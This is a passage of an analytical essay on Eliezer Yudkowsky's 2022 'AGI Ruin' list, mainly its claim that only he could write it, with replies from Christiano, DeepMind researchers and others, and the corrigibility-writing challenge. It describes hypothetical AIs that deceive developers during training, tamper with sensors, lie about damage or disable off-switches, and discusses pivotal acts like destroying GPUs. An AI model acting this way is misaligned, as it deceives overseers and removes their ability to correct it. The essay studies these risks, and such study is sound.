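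This remark and Muehlhauser's about Yudkowsky appear in a chronology that Dai made with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and posted in the discussion. The quotations are more useful than the tool's interpretations, one of which was that Yudkowsky had turned by 2014 or 2015 from a "sovereign" AI, which would look after the whole future, to a "task" AI, which would do one large job such as preventing anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence. Eli Tyre, another commenter, dated the change to about 2016 but wasn't confident. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembered conversations there about using a task AI to destroy the specialised chips that AI needs. She thought it was unclear how far MIRI planned to do this itself and how far it was advising whoever built one first.

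Dai's memory of the institute's answer is less reliable than his memory of his own position. The quotations from 2004 and 2012 show that he recommended other strategies and warned about mistaken proofs. But while defending his account, he noticed that Yudkowsky had not replied to many of his posts and comments, and began to call the dispute an "attempted or proxy debate". Some of the opposition he remembered must have come from other people.

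Yudkowsky also rejected the alternative, enhancing human intelligence, more mildly than "insistence" suggests. In a passage that Dai had quoted in 2011, he wrote that he did "not assign strong confidence" to the claim that Friendly AI was easier or safer than enhancement. If he found a better method of enhancement, he said, "I may switch jobs." The commenter who had worked on the later plan was surprised by this rejection but called it fairly tepid. Dai thought it had probably still influenced many people who deferred to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser, the institute's director, opened his strategy series, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, with Dai's wider question about which way to nudge the future. The introduction lists a Friendly AI team as one option alongside raising awareness, confining AGI, and influencing which technologies arrive first.

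Dai has better evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about philosophy. He found an old exchange in which Yudkowsky said he would not "flinch from" trying to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI by himself. Dai had asked him at the time how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. The commenter who had worked on the later plan agreed that Yudkowsky seemed too sure he could find the answers, but didn't think the exchange showed that Yudkowsky would have believed he had found them when he hadn't.

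Habryka also reread some of the old discussions, and became more convinced that there had been a real debate about whether to build the AI. He gave Dai some credit for being right early, but thought that MIRI had behaved as Shulman predicted by giving up its confidential research when the work failed. Dai was less reassured. He thought everyone was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", since a design that almost worked might have led MIRI to destroy the world. MIRI stopped without ever having to decide whether to switch on a machine that its own staff believed was safe.

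## The 2022 List of Lethalities and its argument from sole authorship

Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI Ruin*, better known as the List of Lethalities, on 5 June 2022. By then he thought nobody was on course to align an AGI before one killed everyone, and most of the post explains why. In the last seven of its 43 items, he argued that the field of AI safety was failing. One of his reasons was that after twenty-one years he was still the person writing the list.

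### The first 36 items

Yudkowsky described the post as a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He had given up on writing an orderly one after several tries, because different readers wanted different objections answered first. He set a low standard for success, saying he would accept any AGI that did some enormous and useful piece of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also didn't think the problem was impossible in principle. If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

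In items 1 to 9, Yudkowsky argues that people have to succeed at the first serious attempt and within a time limit. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but nobody survives the failure of a powerful enough AI. Caution by the leading developer only buys time, because he expected five others to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader could. Items 10 to 36 cover technical difficulties. One is that developers have to train an AI while it is too weak to hurt anybody, and then rely on it to keep behaving well once it is strong.

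Whether these arguments are sound, including the one about first attempts, does not depend on who wrote them.

### Items 37 to 43

In item 37, Yudkowsky compares AI safety researchers to optimistic young scientists who ignore the cynical veterans of their field. Such scientists usually learn from failure and become the next generation's veterans. His example of early optimism is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, whose organisers expected significant progress in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. He argues that the first major failure with AGI would leave no one alive to become a veteran, so researchers should adopt the veterans' pessimism immediately.

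In item 38, Yudkowsky wrote that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He thought the field had no way of recognising real progress, and that a billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise.

In item 39 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he worked out the dangers from "the null string". The records support this only if he meant that nobody talked him into his view. He found it hard to expect real alignment work from people who had waited for somebody else to persuade them, and he didn't know how to teach the ability to notice lethal problems unprompted. When a reader questioned the remark, he changed it to a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs". He named five writers who could count as having told him that the subject was important, including Drexler and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge but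 not Bostrom, and said that they "didn't argue me out of anything".

In item 40, Yudkowsky wrote that paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment work, because they would not know where the real difficulties were. He added that the funders couldn't tell good work from bad "without me standing over their shoulders evaluating everything", and that he didn't have the stamina for that. He was claiming a unique ability to judge research. Taken literally, this means that no funder could hire another competent judge, however much money they had.

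He conceded that very talented people who were interested and had done the reading, especially those in their twenties, had a better chance than a random person. He also had slightly more hope for a different funding method, in which funders promise to pay large rewards for good work once it is done. A commenter from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets offered to help set this up, and another said his team was about to receive a grant for a similar scheme. But somebody still has to decide which work deserves a reward, so if funders can't recognise good work without Yudkowsky, the scheme helps only to the extent that good work becomes easier to recognise with time.

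Item 41 contains the argument from authorship. Yudkowsky wrote that reading the document cannot make anyone a core alignment researcher. That requires "the ability to spontaneously write it from scratch without anybody else prompting you", which he said makes someone a peer of its author. He had been busy with other things for about five years, so others had time to write such a document first, but he said "nobody apparently did". He dated his own entry into the subject to twenty-one years earlier, or 2001, the year of *Creating Friendly AI* rather than the year he co-founded the institute. He wrote that other effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money or careers, had noticed the danger seven years before the post, and the general public two years before. Because he was still the one writing the list, he concluded that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that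 can do that". He added that he had tried very hard to replace himself.

According to item 42, a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades ago. Yudkowsky wrote that in this world he could immediately point to the gaping holes in every candidate plan, and that most organisations had no plan because he hadn't taken the time to "personally yell at them". He was being sarcastic, and a few lines later called himself their "personal angel", so it would be unfair to read this as a literal explanation. But he was serious in claiming that organisations don't look for lethal problems unless he makes them do so.

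He ends, in item 43, by describing a better world. The entire job of pointing out lethal problems would not fall to "one tired guy with health problems" there. Half the people who went into string theory would have gone into alignment instead. Many people would raise new dangers, and nobody would treat them as special, because that would be "just what normal geniuses there do". He thought many such worlds would die too.

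### A misfortune and a claim

Yudkowsky presents his position as bad news in each of these passages. He wanted dozens of people like him to exist and took their absence as a sign that everyone would die.

In item 41, he also conceded that some of his analysis was guaranteed to be wrong, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". He allowed that somebody else might have known all of it but not tried to write it up because they couldn't write clearly. He wasn't very hopeful that this was true, but he counted it as one place where a miracle might happen.

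Yudkowsky may have regretted being the "only one gamepiece that can do that," but the word "can" still makes this a claim of unique ability. It resembles his sentence from 2000 about being the only one who could make the effort, though at that time he thought his ability might save the world. In 2022 he thought only he could properly describe the danger, and he did not expect to avert it. He was not quite claiming to be irreplaceable, since by his account the work was not getting done even with him.

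### The argument step by step

Items 37 to 43 are not in the form of a proof, but the argument about authorship goes roughly like this:

1. To survive AGI, humanity needs people who can find and fix the flaws in current ideas about alignment.
2. Anyone able to do that could have written the list unprompted.
3. Anyone able to write it would probably have done so in the five years when Yudkowsky was busy.
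4. Nobody else did.
5. So probably nobody but Yudkowsky has the ability.
6. Yudkowsky doesn't have the stamina to do the work himself.
7. A world that was going to survive would by now have many such people, and a plan.
8. So this world is probably not going to survive.

Yudkowsky explicitly says that the two abilities in the second step are the same, but his own history suggests that someone can have one without the other. He says Marcello Herreshoff was much quicker than he was at proofs. Alignment research evidently needs some abilities that Yudkowsky lacked, and writing the list doesn't test for them. For example, someone might be very good at repairing a proposed design once another person has pointed out its flaws.

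The word "unprompted" raises a further difficulty, because Yudkowsky had been publishing his arguments for two decades, and most people who might have worked out the dangers for themselves had read him first. In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, he remarked that most people may not realise "how much of this entire field is myself wearing various trenchcoats", apparently meaning that he had originated many ideas that people know from other writers. If this large claim of authorship is true, then nearly everyone in the field had been prompted by him, and we can learn little about them from their failure to write the list unprompted.

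### How much the silence shows

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Nobody else's list appeared, and the strength of that step depends on how surprising this would be if other people were able to write one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 people other than Yudkowsky could have written the list, and that each independently had a 5% chance of doing so in the five years. The chance that none of them did is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If nobody else could have written it, that chance is 100%, which is about 4.7 times as high. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore now be about 82% confident that only Yudkowsky could have written it.

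If each of the 30 had only a 1% chance, the chance of silence would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and the factor would fall to 1.35. The same person should then be only about 57% confident, barely more than before. If each had a 20% chance, silence would happen about once in 800 times, and Yudkowsky's inference would be very strong.

The argument therefore depends on how much reason other people had to write such a list. Yudkowsky was able to write it and believed that everyone's life was at stake, yet he spent about five years on other things. Since he had the strongest motive, his delay is some evidence that others could easily have put it off for longer. In his defence, he had already written a great deal on the subject, and he blamed the delay on poor health as well as other work.

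The calculation also assumes that the 30 people decide independently. Many of them might have been waiting for Yudkowsky, whose views the list was meant to explain. If there was a 50% chance that all of them left it to him, and otherwise each had a 5% chance of writing it, the chance that none of them would write it rises to about 61% and the factor drops from 4.7 to about 1.6.

A small group of able people would be very hard to detect this way. If there were only five others, at 5% each, there would be a 77% chance of silence, so silence is only weak evidence that there is one able person rather than six. This helps Yudkowsky's practical conclusion more than it hurts it, because six is still tiny compared with half of the world's string theorists. He could have written "very few gamepieces" and been nearly as worried, but he wrote "only one", which silence can't establish.

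### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research nonprofit, replied two weeks later with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). It lists his agreements and then a longer series of disagreements, mostly without arguing for them. The last disagreement is about item 41.

He denied that other people should have been expected to prioritize writing such a document. He thought the list was aimed mostly at rhetoric or teaching and was not a particularly helpful contribution to research. In terms of the example, he was saying that each able person's chance was low. He also denied that the list measures ability. He wrote that it collects points people had made before, so it mostly reflects on Yudkowsky as a writer, and that the ideas it treats as important depend on what Yudkowsky happens to focus on.

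Finally, he thought others were making more careful arguments about more important difficulties. His example was ARC's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. He counted at least ten difficulties in the report that were as serious as the roughly twenty technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. For example, an AI rewarded for what its sensors show can tamper with the sensors, and an AI trained on human judgements will learn to copy people's mistakes. He estimated that about half of the ten also appear in Yudkowsky's list and thought the rest were, if anything, more important because they affect methods people might really use.

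Christiano was comparing Yudkowsky's document with one from his own organisation, so his opinion of which difficulties matter more isn't neutral, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on it. A reader who had skimmed the ARC report told Christiano that he had found nothing like a central list of difficulties, and that collecting them in one place would be useful. Christiano replied that the report was organised around possible solutions and what was wrong with each, and that he doubted a list would have been better. He knew of many lethal difficulties and had written them up, but hadn't produced a list of lethalities because he preferred another format.

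Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky about more than his reply to item 41 suggests. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. He agreed that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because people are drawn to the easiest research, and that relatively few researchers concentrate on what matters most. This is a milder version of item 38, from someone who worked in the field and had no reason to disparage it. He also agreed that no existing plan was very likely to work without a lot of revision, and that a clearer plan would be better. But he did not think worlds where humanity survives have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for, and he saw no reason to defer to Yudkowsky about what successful plans look like.

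He was similarly doubtful about item 37. Yudkowsky's statements about how research progresses did not seem to him to be based on the history of science or on experience of a working academic field. He mentioned two of Yudkowsky's predictions that had gone badly: that physicists would turn out to be wrong about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and that real AI would come from a small group rather than a large industry.

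One of Christiano's criticisms partly supports Yudkowsky. He complained that the arguments behind Yudkowsky's position mostly hadn't been written down in public, where people could examine them. If so, there was useful writing that nobody had done. Christiano thought this was a job for people who considered Yudkowsky's position important. On that view, the lack of such writing reflects on those who shared Yudkowsky's outlook, but it is little evidence about researchers who thought he was wrong about half of it.

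### Researchers who agreed with Christiano

A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment research had privately written his own list of disagreements before he saw Christiano's, and the two lists overlapped a good deal. He, too, thought it plausible that other researchers had not written a List of Lethalities because it wasn't especially helpful and they did not see it as a priority.

He thought it "insane" to say that people are unlikely to make progress on alignment unless they discovered the problem for themselves. Nobody expects this of people who work on climate change. The comparison is fair to item 39 as Yudkowsky wrote it, but a related idea is more reasonable. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and correct their mistakes, whereas alignment researchers may have to notice a fatal problem before anything goes wrong. It makes sense to want people who can do that, but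 someone who learned about AI risk from another person's essay may still be able to.

Other researchers commented that they broadly agreed with Christiano where he and Yudkowsky differed. A later reviewer of Christiano's post judged that most people working on the problem had been closer to Christiano on those points and mostly still were. Agreement among researchers is weak evidence here, because Yudkowsky claims in item 38 that most of them can't recognise good work. But if their agreement can't count against him, he needs some other way for the field to show him he is wrong.

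### Defences of the list

Some defenders said that critics had misunderstood Yudkowsky's complaint. The commenter Vaniver agreed that *AGI Ruin* contained little new and thought its main value was having everything in one short document. As he understood it, Yudkowsky was asking why nobody else seemed to be discovering new items to add. Vaniver thought *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known paper by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others, was great, but he remembered it as something that had been prompted. He imagined Yudkowsky reading it and feeling that he was learning nothing new and that somebody had made an old idea respectable enough to publish.

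This is a better complaint than the one about the list because it is about discoveries, which have more to do with research ability than compiling a summary does. It is also harder to check, because it depends on knowing what Yudkowsky had already thought of, including ideas he had not published.

Hubinger partly tested the argument. Yudkowsky invited him to name foreseeable difficulties that the list had left out, with "bonus points" for any that Yudkowsky hadn't invented. Hubinger named five off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for looking inside an AI could not show that it was safe without access to how it was trained, because a deceptive AI might have hidden its intentions with cryptography. Yudkowsky encouraged him to turn the five into a full post and keep going for as long as he could. He added that he had been trying to list "difficulties more central than those",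 though many people could benefit from a list of a hundred less central ones.

Yudkowsky's reply was generous, but it changed the test. Hubinger had shown that he could add items, and the dispute was now about which items were central. Another commenter pointed out that people probably disagree about that. If Yudkowsky decides what is central, only someone who shares his sense of what matters can qualify as his peer, and Christiano had objected to that standard.

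Another defender accepted that Hubinger and others had covered much of the ground but found *AGI Ruin* clearer and franker about how doomed things looked. He compared three items with the passages Hubinger had offered as equivalents. He largely agreed with Hubinger about two of them but thought Hubinger was quite wrong about the third, which concerns whether a machine can imitate human writing without thinking dangerous thoughts of its own. He concluded that Yudkowsky was "more on the mark here than the rest of us manage". This defence is useful because other people can repeat the comparison.

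Eric Rogstad questioned the premise on Twitter. He wrote that the post collected Yudkowsky's thoughts on why safe AI is hard, and asked why anybody else would have written it. People don't normally ask why nobody else produced a given useful summary, he argued. He thought it would have been quite reasonable for Yudkowsky to wonder in 2007 why he was the only one really looking into the problem, but by 2022 this post didn't seem to him to add that much to what Yudkowsky and others had already published.

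Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered that the list was true as far as he knew and that its details mattered. He described what he thought other civilisations would have done, and the discussion turned to whether anyone could usefully have written such a list in 1980. One reader thought not, since the AI of the time consisted of toy programs that people could inspect line by line. A defender replied that in most worlds that survive, researchers would have kept their results private almost from the start and chosen kinds of AI that were easier to align.

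Vaniver was surprised that I. J. Good hadn't written an early version of the list. Someone else pointed out that the novelist George Eliot in 1879 and Alan Turing in 1951 had both imagined machines taking over, but only as speculation about where the universe was heading, and called planning to do something about it "an additional act of audacity". That credits Yudkowsky with a real contribution, but he would have to share the credit with Good and Bostrom, who had both suggested giving machines the right aims.

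Thomas Kwa found a weakness in the last two steps of the argument. Yudkowsky and Bensinger were describing what a surviving world would probably look like, but what matters is how likely a world that looks like this one is to survive. Suppose that only one surviving world in ten manages without a plan, and that no doomed world has one. If 100 worlds survive and 100 are doomed, then 10 of the 110 worlds without a plan survive, or about 9%. If 900 survive and 100 are doomed, then 90 of the 190 without a plan survive, or about 47%. The answer depends on what share of all worlds survive, and therefore on how hard alignment is. Items 42 and 43 don't establish that, so their argument depends on the technical items.

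Kwa added that he might have used the same method to forecast nuclear annihilation, by asking whether civilisation seemed competent enough for the problem. He allowed that the method seems to work for someone already fairly certain how hard the problem is. Most of Yudkowsky's critics did not share his confidence about the difficulty.

### Tone, and why people stay quiet

One reader of *AGI Ruin* thanked Yudkowsky for building the AI safety field and was sorry that he felt it all rested on him. The reader thought most of the post was good, but objected to insulting people who might help and demanding that they acknowledge he was smarter. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't convey how bad things were without saying such things. He had spent years being politer and less personal, and people had nodded and gone on with their lives. He didn't expect the new approach to work either, but thought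 it better to fail in a different way.

The replies were mixed. One reader said the blunter tone had led him to make different decisions about his life. A master's student in machine learning, who had discovered Yudkowsky's earlier work that week and loved it, thought the post would scare off the person who might solve the problem. Nobody had systematic evidence, and one commenter suggested finding out how the post affected readers.

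The effect on readers matters to item 41 because people may keep quiet for reasons unrelated to ability. When Yudkowsky learned that the graduate student had written down his disagreements but not published them, he asked, "Why privately?!" He worried that people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. He also compared this with his own experience of having been "first to say everybody's dead", after which he thought others had quickly changed how they talked. He was claiming priority there only for saying it so bluntly.

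Another commenter told Yudkowsky that he had a blind spot about being a community leader. The commenter argued that if someone so respected writes a long, angry post about how nobody else can do original work, people will stop offering ideas. Yudkowsky suspected that the student had expected criticism from other people as well. A third commenter agreed, but thought that Yudkowsky could make people much less afraid of criticism.

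The student gave his reasons in order of importance. Turning his notes into a proper post seemed like more effort than it was worth. As a newcomer, he didn't want people to think he was rambling about a subject he barely understood. He expected somebody better known to publish a better reply, and Christiano did. He was also anxious about posting and worried that his anger at the list would show. Another researcher wrote that he disagreed with many points in the list but hadn't published his objections because he didn't expect them to be useful.

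Both men had criticisms of Yudkowsky that they kept to themselves after his post. Item 41 is about a list of dangers, and about the five years before the post, so the match isn't exact. Fear of contradicting him wouldn't have stopped anyone from writing a list he agreed with. But the student's main reasons, the effort involved and the expectation that somebody better placed would do it, also apply to a List of Lethalities. They suggest that 1% is a more realistic estimate than 20% of the chance that an able person would have written one.

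On 19 June, about two hours after Christiano's post appeared, Yudkowsky also challenged other people to write a similar document on one part of the problem. This was a more direct test than waiting to see who wrote what.

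## Whether others could have written the list

Researchers had published accounts of many of the list's difficulties before June 2022, though in separate documents with different purposes. Comparing those documents with *AGI Ruin* can show which dangers other people already knew about, but not how they learned of them. How they learned matters for item 41 because Yudkowsky required people to write the list without prompting.

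### Earlier documents

Yudkowsky left the most basic arguments out of the list. In the preamble he assumes readers already accept orthogonality, the idea that a highly intelligent AI can have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will pursue many of the same things. For example, staying switched on and having more resources would help an AI achieve nearly any goal. Nick Bostrom named both ideas in 2012, and he had argued for orthogonality against Yudkowsky in 1998.

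According to item 3, most of the danger comes from having to get a dangerously intelligent AI right on the first try. Holden Karnofsky relied on a similar idea in 2012 when he objected that nobody could test the Singularity Institute's plan along the way. But his example was an AI that programmers had deliberately designed, so he had little reason to discuss how training can go wrong, which is the subject of much of Yudkowsky's list.

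*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, argues that training an AI to score well on some measure may produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one the developers were scoring. The paper calls such a system a mesa-optimizer. In item 16, Yudkowsky makes the same point with natural selection, which favored human ancestors who passed on their genes but produced people who don't pursue that goal and who invented contraception. The paper adds that a mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might behave well in training to keep its goal from being changed, then stop once it is safe to do so. One of the list's defenders, commenting on *AGI Ruin*, thought this very close to item 14, which says that some problems may first appear when an AI can really defeat its makers.

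The Alignment Research Center's report on eliciting latent knowledge (2021) overlaps with items 18 to 20, on misleading sensors and fallible human judges. In item 19, Yudkowsky writes that no known test of a webcam's picture guarantees that the people outside its view are safe. Paul Christiano estimated that about half of the report's ten or so serious difficulties are also in the list. If he was right, the report contains about a quarter of the list's roughly twenty technical difficulties.

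| Earlier text | What it shares with the list | What it mostly leaves out | Connection with Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's critique (2012) | The danger of relying on a plan nobody can test in stages (item 3) | How training produces the wrong goals (items 10–17) | Written in reply to his institute's plan |
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) | Learned goals that differ from the intended ones, and deception (items 14 and 16) | Competition between developers and how to stop it (items 4–7) | He had described a similar danger earlier, as "optimization daemons" |
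| The Alignment Research Center's report (2021) | Misleading sensors and human error (items 18–20) | Competition between developers and how to stop it (items 4–7) | Christiano had discussed AI with him before |

None of the three texts could replace the list, and even together they lack its account of competition. But they show that other people could explain several of the list's main technical difficulties, sometimes in much more detail. They are weaker evidence that anyone noticed the difficulties unprompted, because all three come from people who knew Yudkowsky's work or were answering it.

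### Disagreement as a reason not to write it

The earlier texts mostly leave out Yudkowsky's argument for a "pivotal act", which many researchers reject. In items 4 to 7, he argues that one safe AI is not enough, because another developer will build an unsafe one within a few years. He concludes that somebody has to use a safe AI to do a single very large deed that stops everybody else from building an unsafe one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he doesn't recommend this. At least six of the first 36 items depend on the need for such an act.

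Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit. A researcher who believes this won't write items 5 to 7, however able she is. Some of the ablest candidates thought parts of Yudkowsky's list were false, so the absence of a second list may not reflect the lack of ability that item 41 infers from it.

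Christiano also disputed some of the technical items. In item 13, Yudkowsky warns that many problems will appear only after AIs can deceive their developers, so experiments on earlier systems won't reveal them. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, everybody dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the other problems, so he thought the item barely changed the chance of success. He also found natural selection a weak analogy for training, because developers can shape what they train, and suggested animal breeding as a better one. He was willing to believe that people bred for friendliness would stay friendly at any level of ability humans have now.

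He agreed with other items and restated them in his own words. For example, he wrote that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally produce an AI that wants the reward, which is close to item 16. Because he wrote this after reading the list, it doesn't prove that he would have produced the item himself, but he obviously understood it well enough to explain it and say where he thought the argument stopped working.

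Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went through the list more systematically in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published on 12 August 2022. They wanted to work out which arguments worried them most and what these implied for their own research. They answered anonymously and spoke only for themselves. In the discussion, one member wrote that most of them would give a low probability to a pivotal act being necessary, if it meant a discrete action by a small group. The team also had ethical objections to thinking in those terms.

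The published tables show how many of the eight agreed with each argument, but they sort each row from agreement to disagreement. If seven people agreed with each of two items, a reader couldn't tell whether the same person had dissented both times. The tables therefore can't show whether any one member accepted nearly the whole list, which would be the most useful fact for identifying someone who might have written it. Eight people at one company are also a small sample, and all of them were responding to Yudkowsky's text.

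The DeepMind alignment team was able to organise such material. *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collected the survey that November with several other posts, including a literature review on how AI might cause a catastrophe. The team chose to compare other people's arguments and explain its own position, which is a reasonable use of researchers' time but would not have satisfied item 41.

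### The challenge to write about corrigibility

Yudkowsky issued his challenge of 19 June 2022 because readers had said many other people could have written his list. He chose one part of the problem, corrigibility, which means an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

Corrigibility is hard to achieve because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. If an AI earns 10 points for bringing coffee and none if somebody switches it off first, it does better by disabling the switch. If the programmers award 12 points for being switched off, it does better by provoking someone into pressing the switch. At exactly 10 points, both outcomes score the same, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and one other author, addressed this problem. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought MIRI had failed to find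 a formula that worked. In item 24 he compares training an AI to be corrigible with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to say, as a special exception, that 222 + 222 = 555.

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was spending an afternoon on a list of corrigibility principles for a novel he was writing online with another author. A "tag" is one author's turn in this kind of story. In the novel, a more careful civilisation, dath ilan, keeps a design for an AI that could do one limited task without destroying the world. His tag was 2,169 words long. He expected to publish it in a day or two and invited readers to write something better overall before then.

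Yudkowsky didn't expect much from the exercise. He wrote that people dislike such tests and that the tests don't persuade anyone. He didn't believe in them himself, because he would fail many that other people had built around things they found easy. But he said he might be wrong about how bad the situation was and might be pleasantly surprised.

A reader asked how Yudkowsky's distrust of tests fitted with his belief that it was important evidence that nobody else had written the list. He could answer that people had five years to write about AI danger and only a day or two for the test, so their earlier silence is stronger evidence than a test result. But his reason for distrusting tests also applies to item 41, since he had two decades of practice writing arguments of this kind.

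#### The lists that people wrote

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen short items in about forty minutes. He grouped them by purpose, such as limiting the AI's pursuit of resources, limiting how much it reasons, setting traps for bad behaviour, and having people oversee it. One of his proposals was to penalise the AI for "mutual information" between itself and distant parts of the world, which measures how much knowing the state of one helps predict the state of the other. Knowing the state of an AI that stays in its laboratory reveals almost nothing about a particular asteroid. If the AI starts mining the asteroid, its plans reveal a lot about where the asteroid will be, and the penalty rises.

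The first reply called this the "Best list so far" and "what to beat". Another reader objected to the third item, an AI whose final goal is to stop existing and whose easiest way to do so is to finish its task, arguing that a powerful AI might destroy the world to make sure nobody could ever rebuild it. Someone else defended the item by comparing the AI to a good teacher, who aims to make herself unnecessary but doesn't walk out in the first lesson. The comparison explains what people would want from such an AI, but not how to make it want that.

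Kulveit thought a capable writer could expand his list to about ten times its length in a few hours to a few days, but he saw no point in doing it himself. In August 2023 someone else published *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, an expanded explanation that took about three hours to write. That writer thought the original deserved more readers, and noted that Kulveit had written it in Yudkowsky's way of thinking rather than his own usual one. The list is therefore evidence that Kulveit could reproduce Yudkowsky's approach, but it doesn't show what he would have written on his own.

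John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, spent one to two hours thinking and up to another hour writing. He wanted the AI to stop at the first sign of trouble and give plenty of information about the cause. It should affect, and think about, only a small region of space and time, and people should be able to follow its reasoning. He pointed out that these principles conflict, because an AI can't avoid accidentally affecting things outside its region without thinking about them. He proposed choosing tasks where the conflict doesn't arise, and otherwise having the AI report an error and stop. He admitted that such a system probably wouldn't do anything useful at first, but said its error messages would make its designers less confused.

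An engineer wrote mostly about safeguards outside the AI, such as special hardware and automatic power cut-offs. For the AI itself, he recommended Lauro Langosco's list as clearer than anything he would have written. Langosco wanted an AI that would do a task with, say, 99% reliability and then stop, because an AI that tries to remove the last 1% chance of failure may take extreme measures. He also wanted the AI to pause and tell its operators if it noticed a flaw in its own design. Langosco said most of his points were unoriginal.

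#### Christiano's answer

Christiano declined to write a list. He didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of properties such as "shuts down when asked", and he predicted that the judging would come down to taste. Instead, he explained why he thought corrigible behaviour might be a natural category.

His example is an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning a house. It can tell the owner, clean up without mentioning it, make a feeble attempt to hide the damage, or replace the vase with a perfect copy and lie about it. Suppose the owner would rate these 9, 7, 2 and 10, where the lie gets the highest score only because the owner believes it. If people correct the AI by rating what it does, small steps away from honesty lower its score, and only a large jump to successful deception raises it.

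Christiano didn't think that training would reliably keep an AI on the honest side, though some people hope it would because the AI would have to pass through low scores to reach the other side. In a reply, he conceded that he couldn't define the gap precisely and that doing so would probably come close to solving the problem. A reader said the comment had given him a better intuition for why corrigibility might be natural than anything else he had read.

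This directly contradicted item 23 of the List of Lethalities, where Yudkowsky says that corrigibility goes against the nature of goal-directed reasoning and cites MIRI's failure to find a formula for it. Christiano had written earlier that day that this failure was little evidence, because society had put very little effort into the problem and MIRI would also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. Christiano failed the test as set because he wrote about the structure of the problem and not its principles, but he may have contributed more to the research than another list would have.

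#### How people judged the results

After Yudkowsky's tag came out, one reader compared it with the lists by Kulveit and Wentworth. His quick estimate was that most of the difference was a matter of taste. He couldn't say that any of them was clearly superior, and he found Yudkowsky's principles less obviously fundamental than the List of Lethalities. Another reader hoped that Yudkowsky and Christiano would both grade the answers. That would have been more informative, especially if neither had known who wrote each one.

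The conditions made failure likely. One commenter pointed out that people able to do the task well tend to be busy and couldn't respond at short notice. Others weren't sure what counted as a principle, since Yudkowsky's examples mixed descriptions of how a safe AI behaves with advice on how to build one. Under those conditions, several useful answers are stronger evidence that others could do the task than a lack of answers would have been that they couldn't.

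They still don't refute item 41. Yudkowsky had chosen the subject, supplied examples and asked people to write, and most of them had been reading about AI risk for years. The exercise tests whether people can write well about a known problem when asked, while item 41 is about whether they would have noticed the problem and written about it without being asked. No contest could test that, because announcing it would prompt people to write.

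The exercise makes it harder to infer from the absence of a list that others lacked the knowledge to write one. Kulveit and Wentworth could produce pages of relevant ideas within a few hours, but apparently had not thought it worth doing before. On this subject, at least, people had not shared things they knew, so what they published over the previous five years is a poor guide to what they could have written.

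### Who invented the ideas

In the challenge, Yudkowsky wrote that, so far as he knew, he had invented every corrigibility principle of this kind except "quantilization" and "myopia". He gave "low impact" and "shutdownability" as examples of his own. This claim is narrower and easier to check than his remark, in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, that much of the field was himself "wearing various trenchcoats".

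Yudkowsky credited quantilization to Jessica Taylor. An AI that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose one that scores well because of a mistake in the scoring. A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random from the best fraction *q* of them. This makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the original collection. If a person would cause a disaster one time in a million and *q* is a tenth, the AI will cause one at most one time in 100,000.

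A self-described amateur who answered the challenge saw that this idea fails if half the options the AI considers would kill everybody. The limit on the chance of disaster is then 0.5 divided by 0.1, or 5, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1.

Yudkowsky wasn't sure who should get the credit for myopia, the principle that an AI should care only about the near future. One reader who replied traced it to Christiano. Another thought "low impact", the principle that an AI should change as little of the world as possible, was so easy to propose that Yudkowsky probably wasn't the first, but named no earlier source. Yudkowsky's claim to that principle is therefore unrefuted, but he qualified it with "so far as I know", so it depends on how well he knew other people's work.

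Credit is harder to assign when one person describes a danger and others develop the idea. Yudkowsky wrote about optimization daemons before *Risks from Learned Optimization* was published, so he has a good claim to part of the credit. Hubinger and his co-authors gave the field the term "mesa-optimizer" and a careful analysis that other researchers could use. Treating their paper as a restatement of Yudkowsky's work would leave out most of what a researcher who learned about the danger from it had learned.

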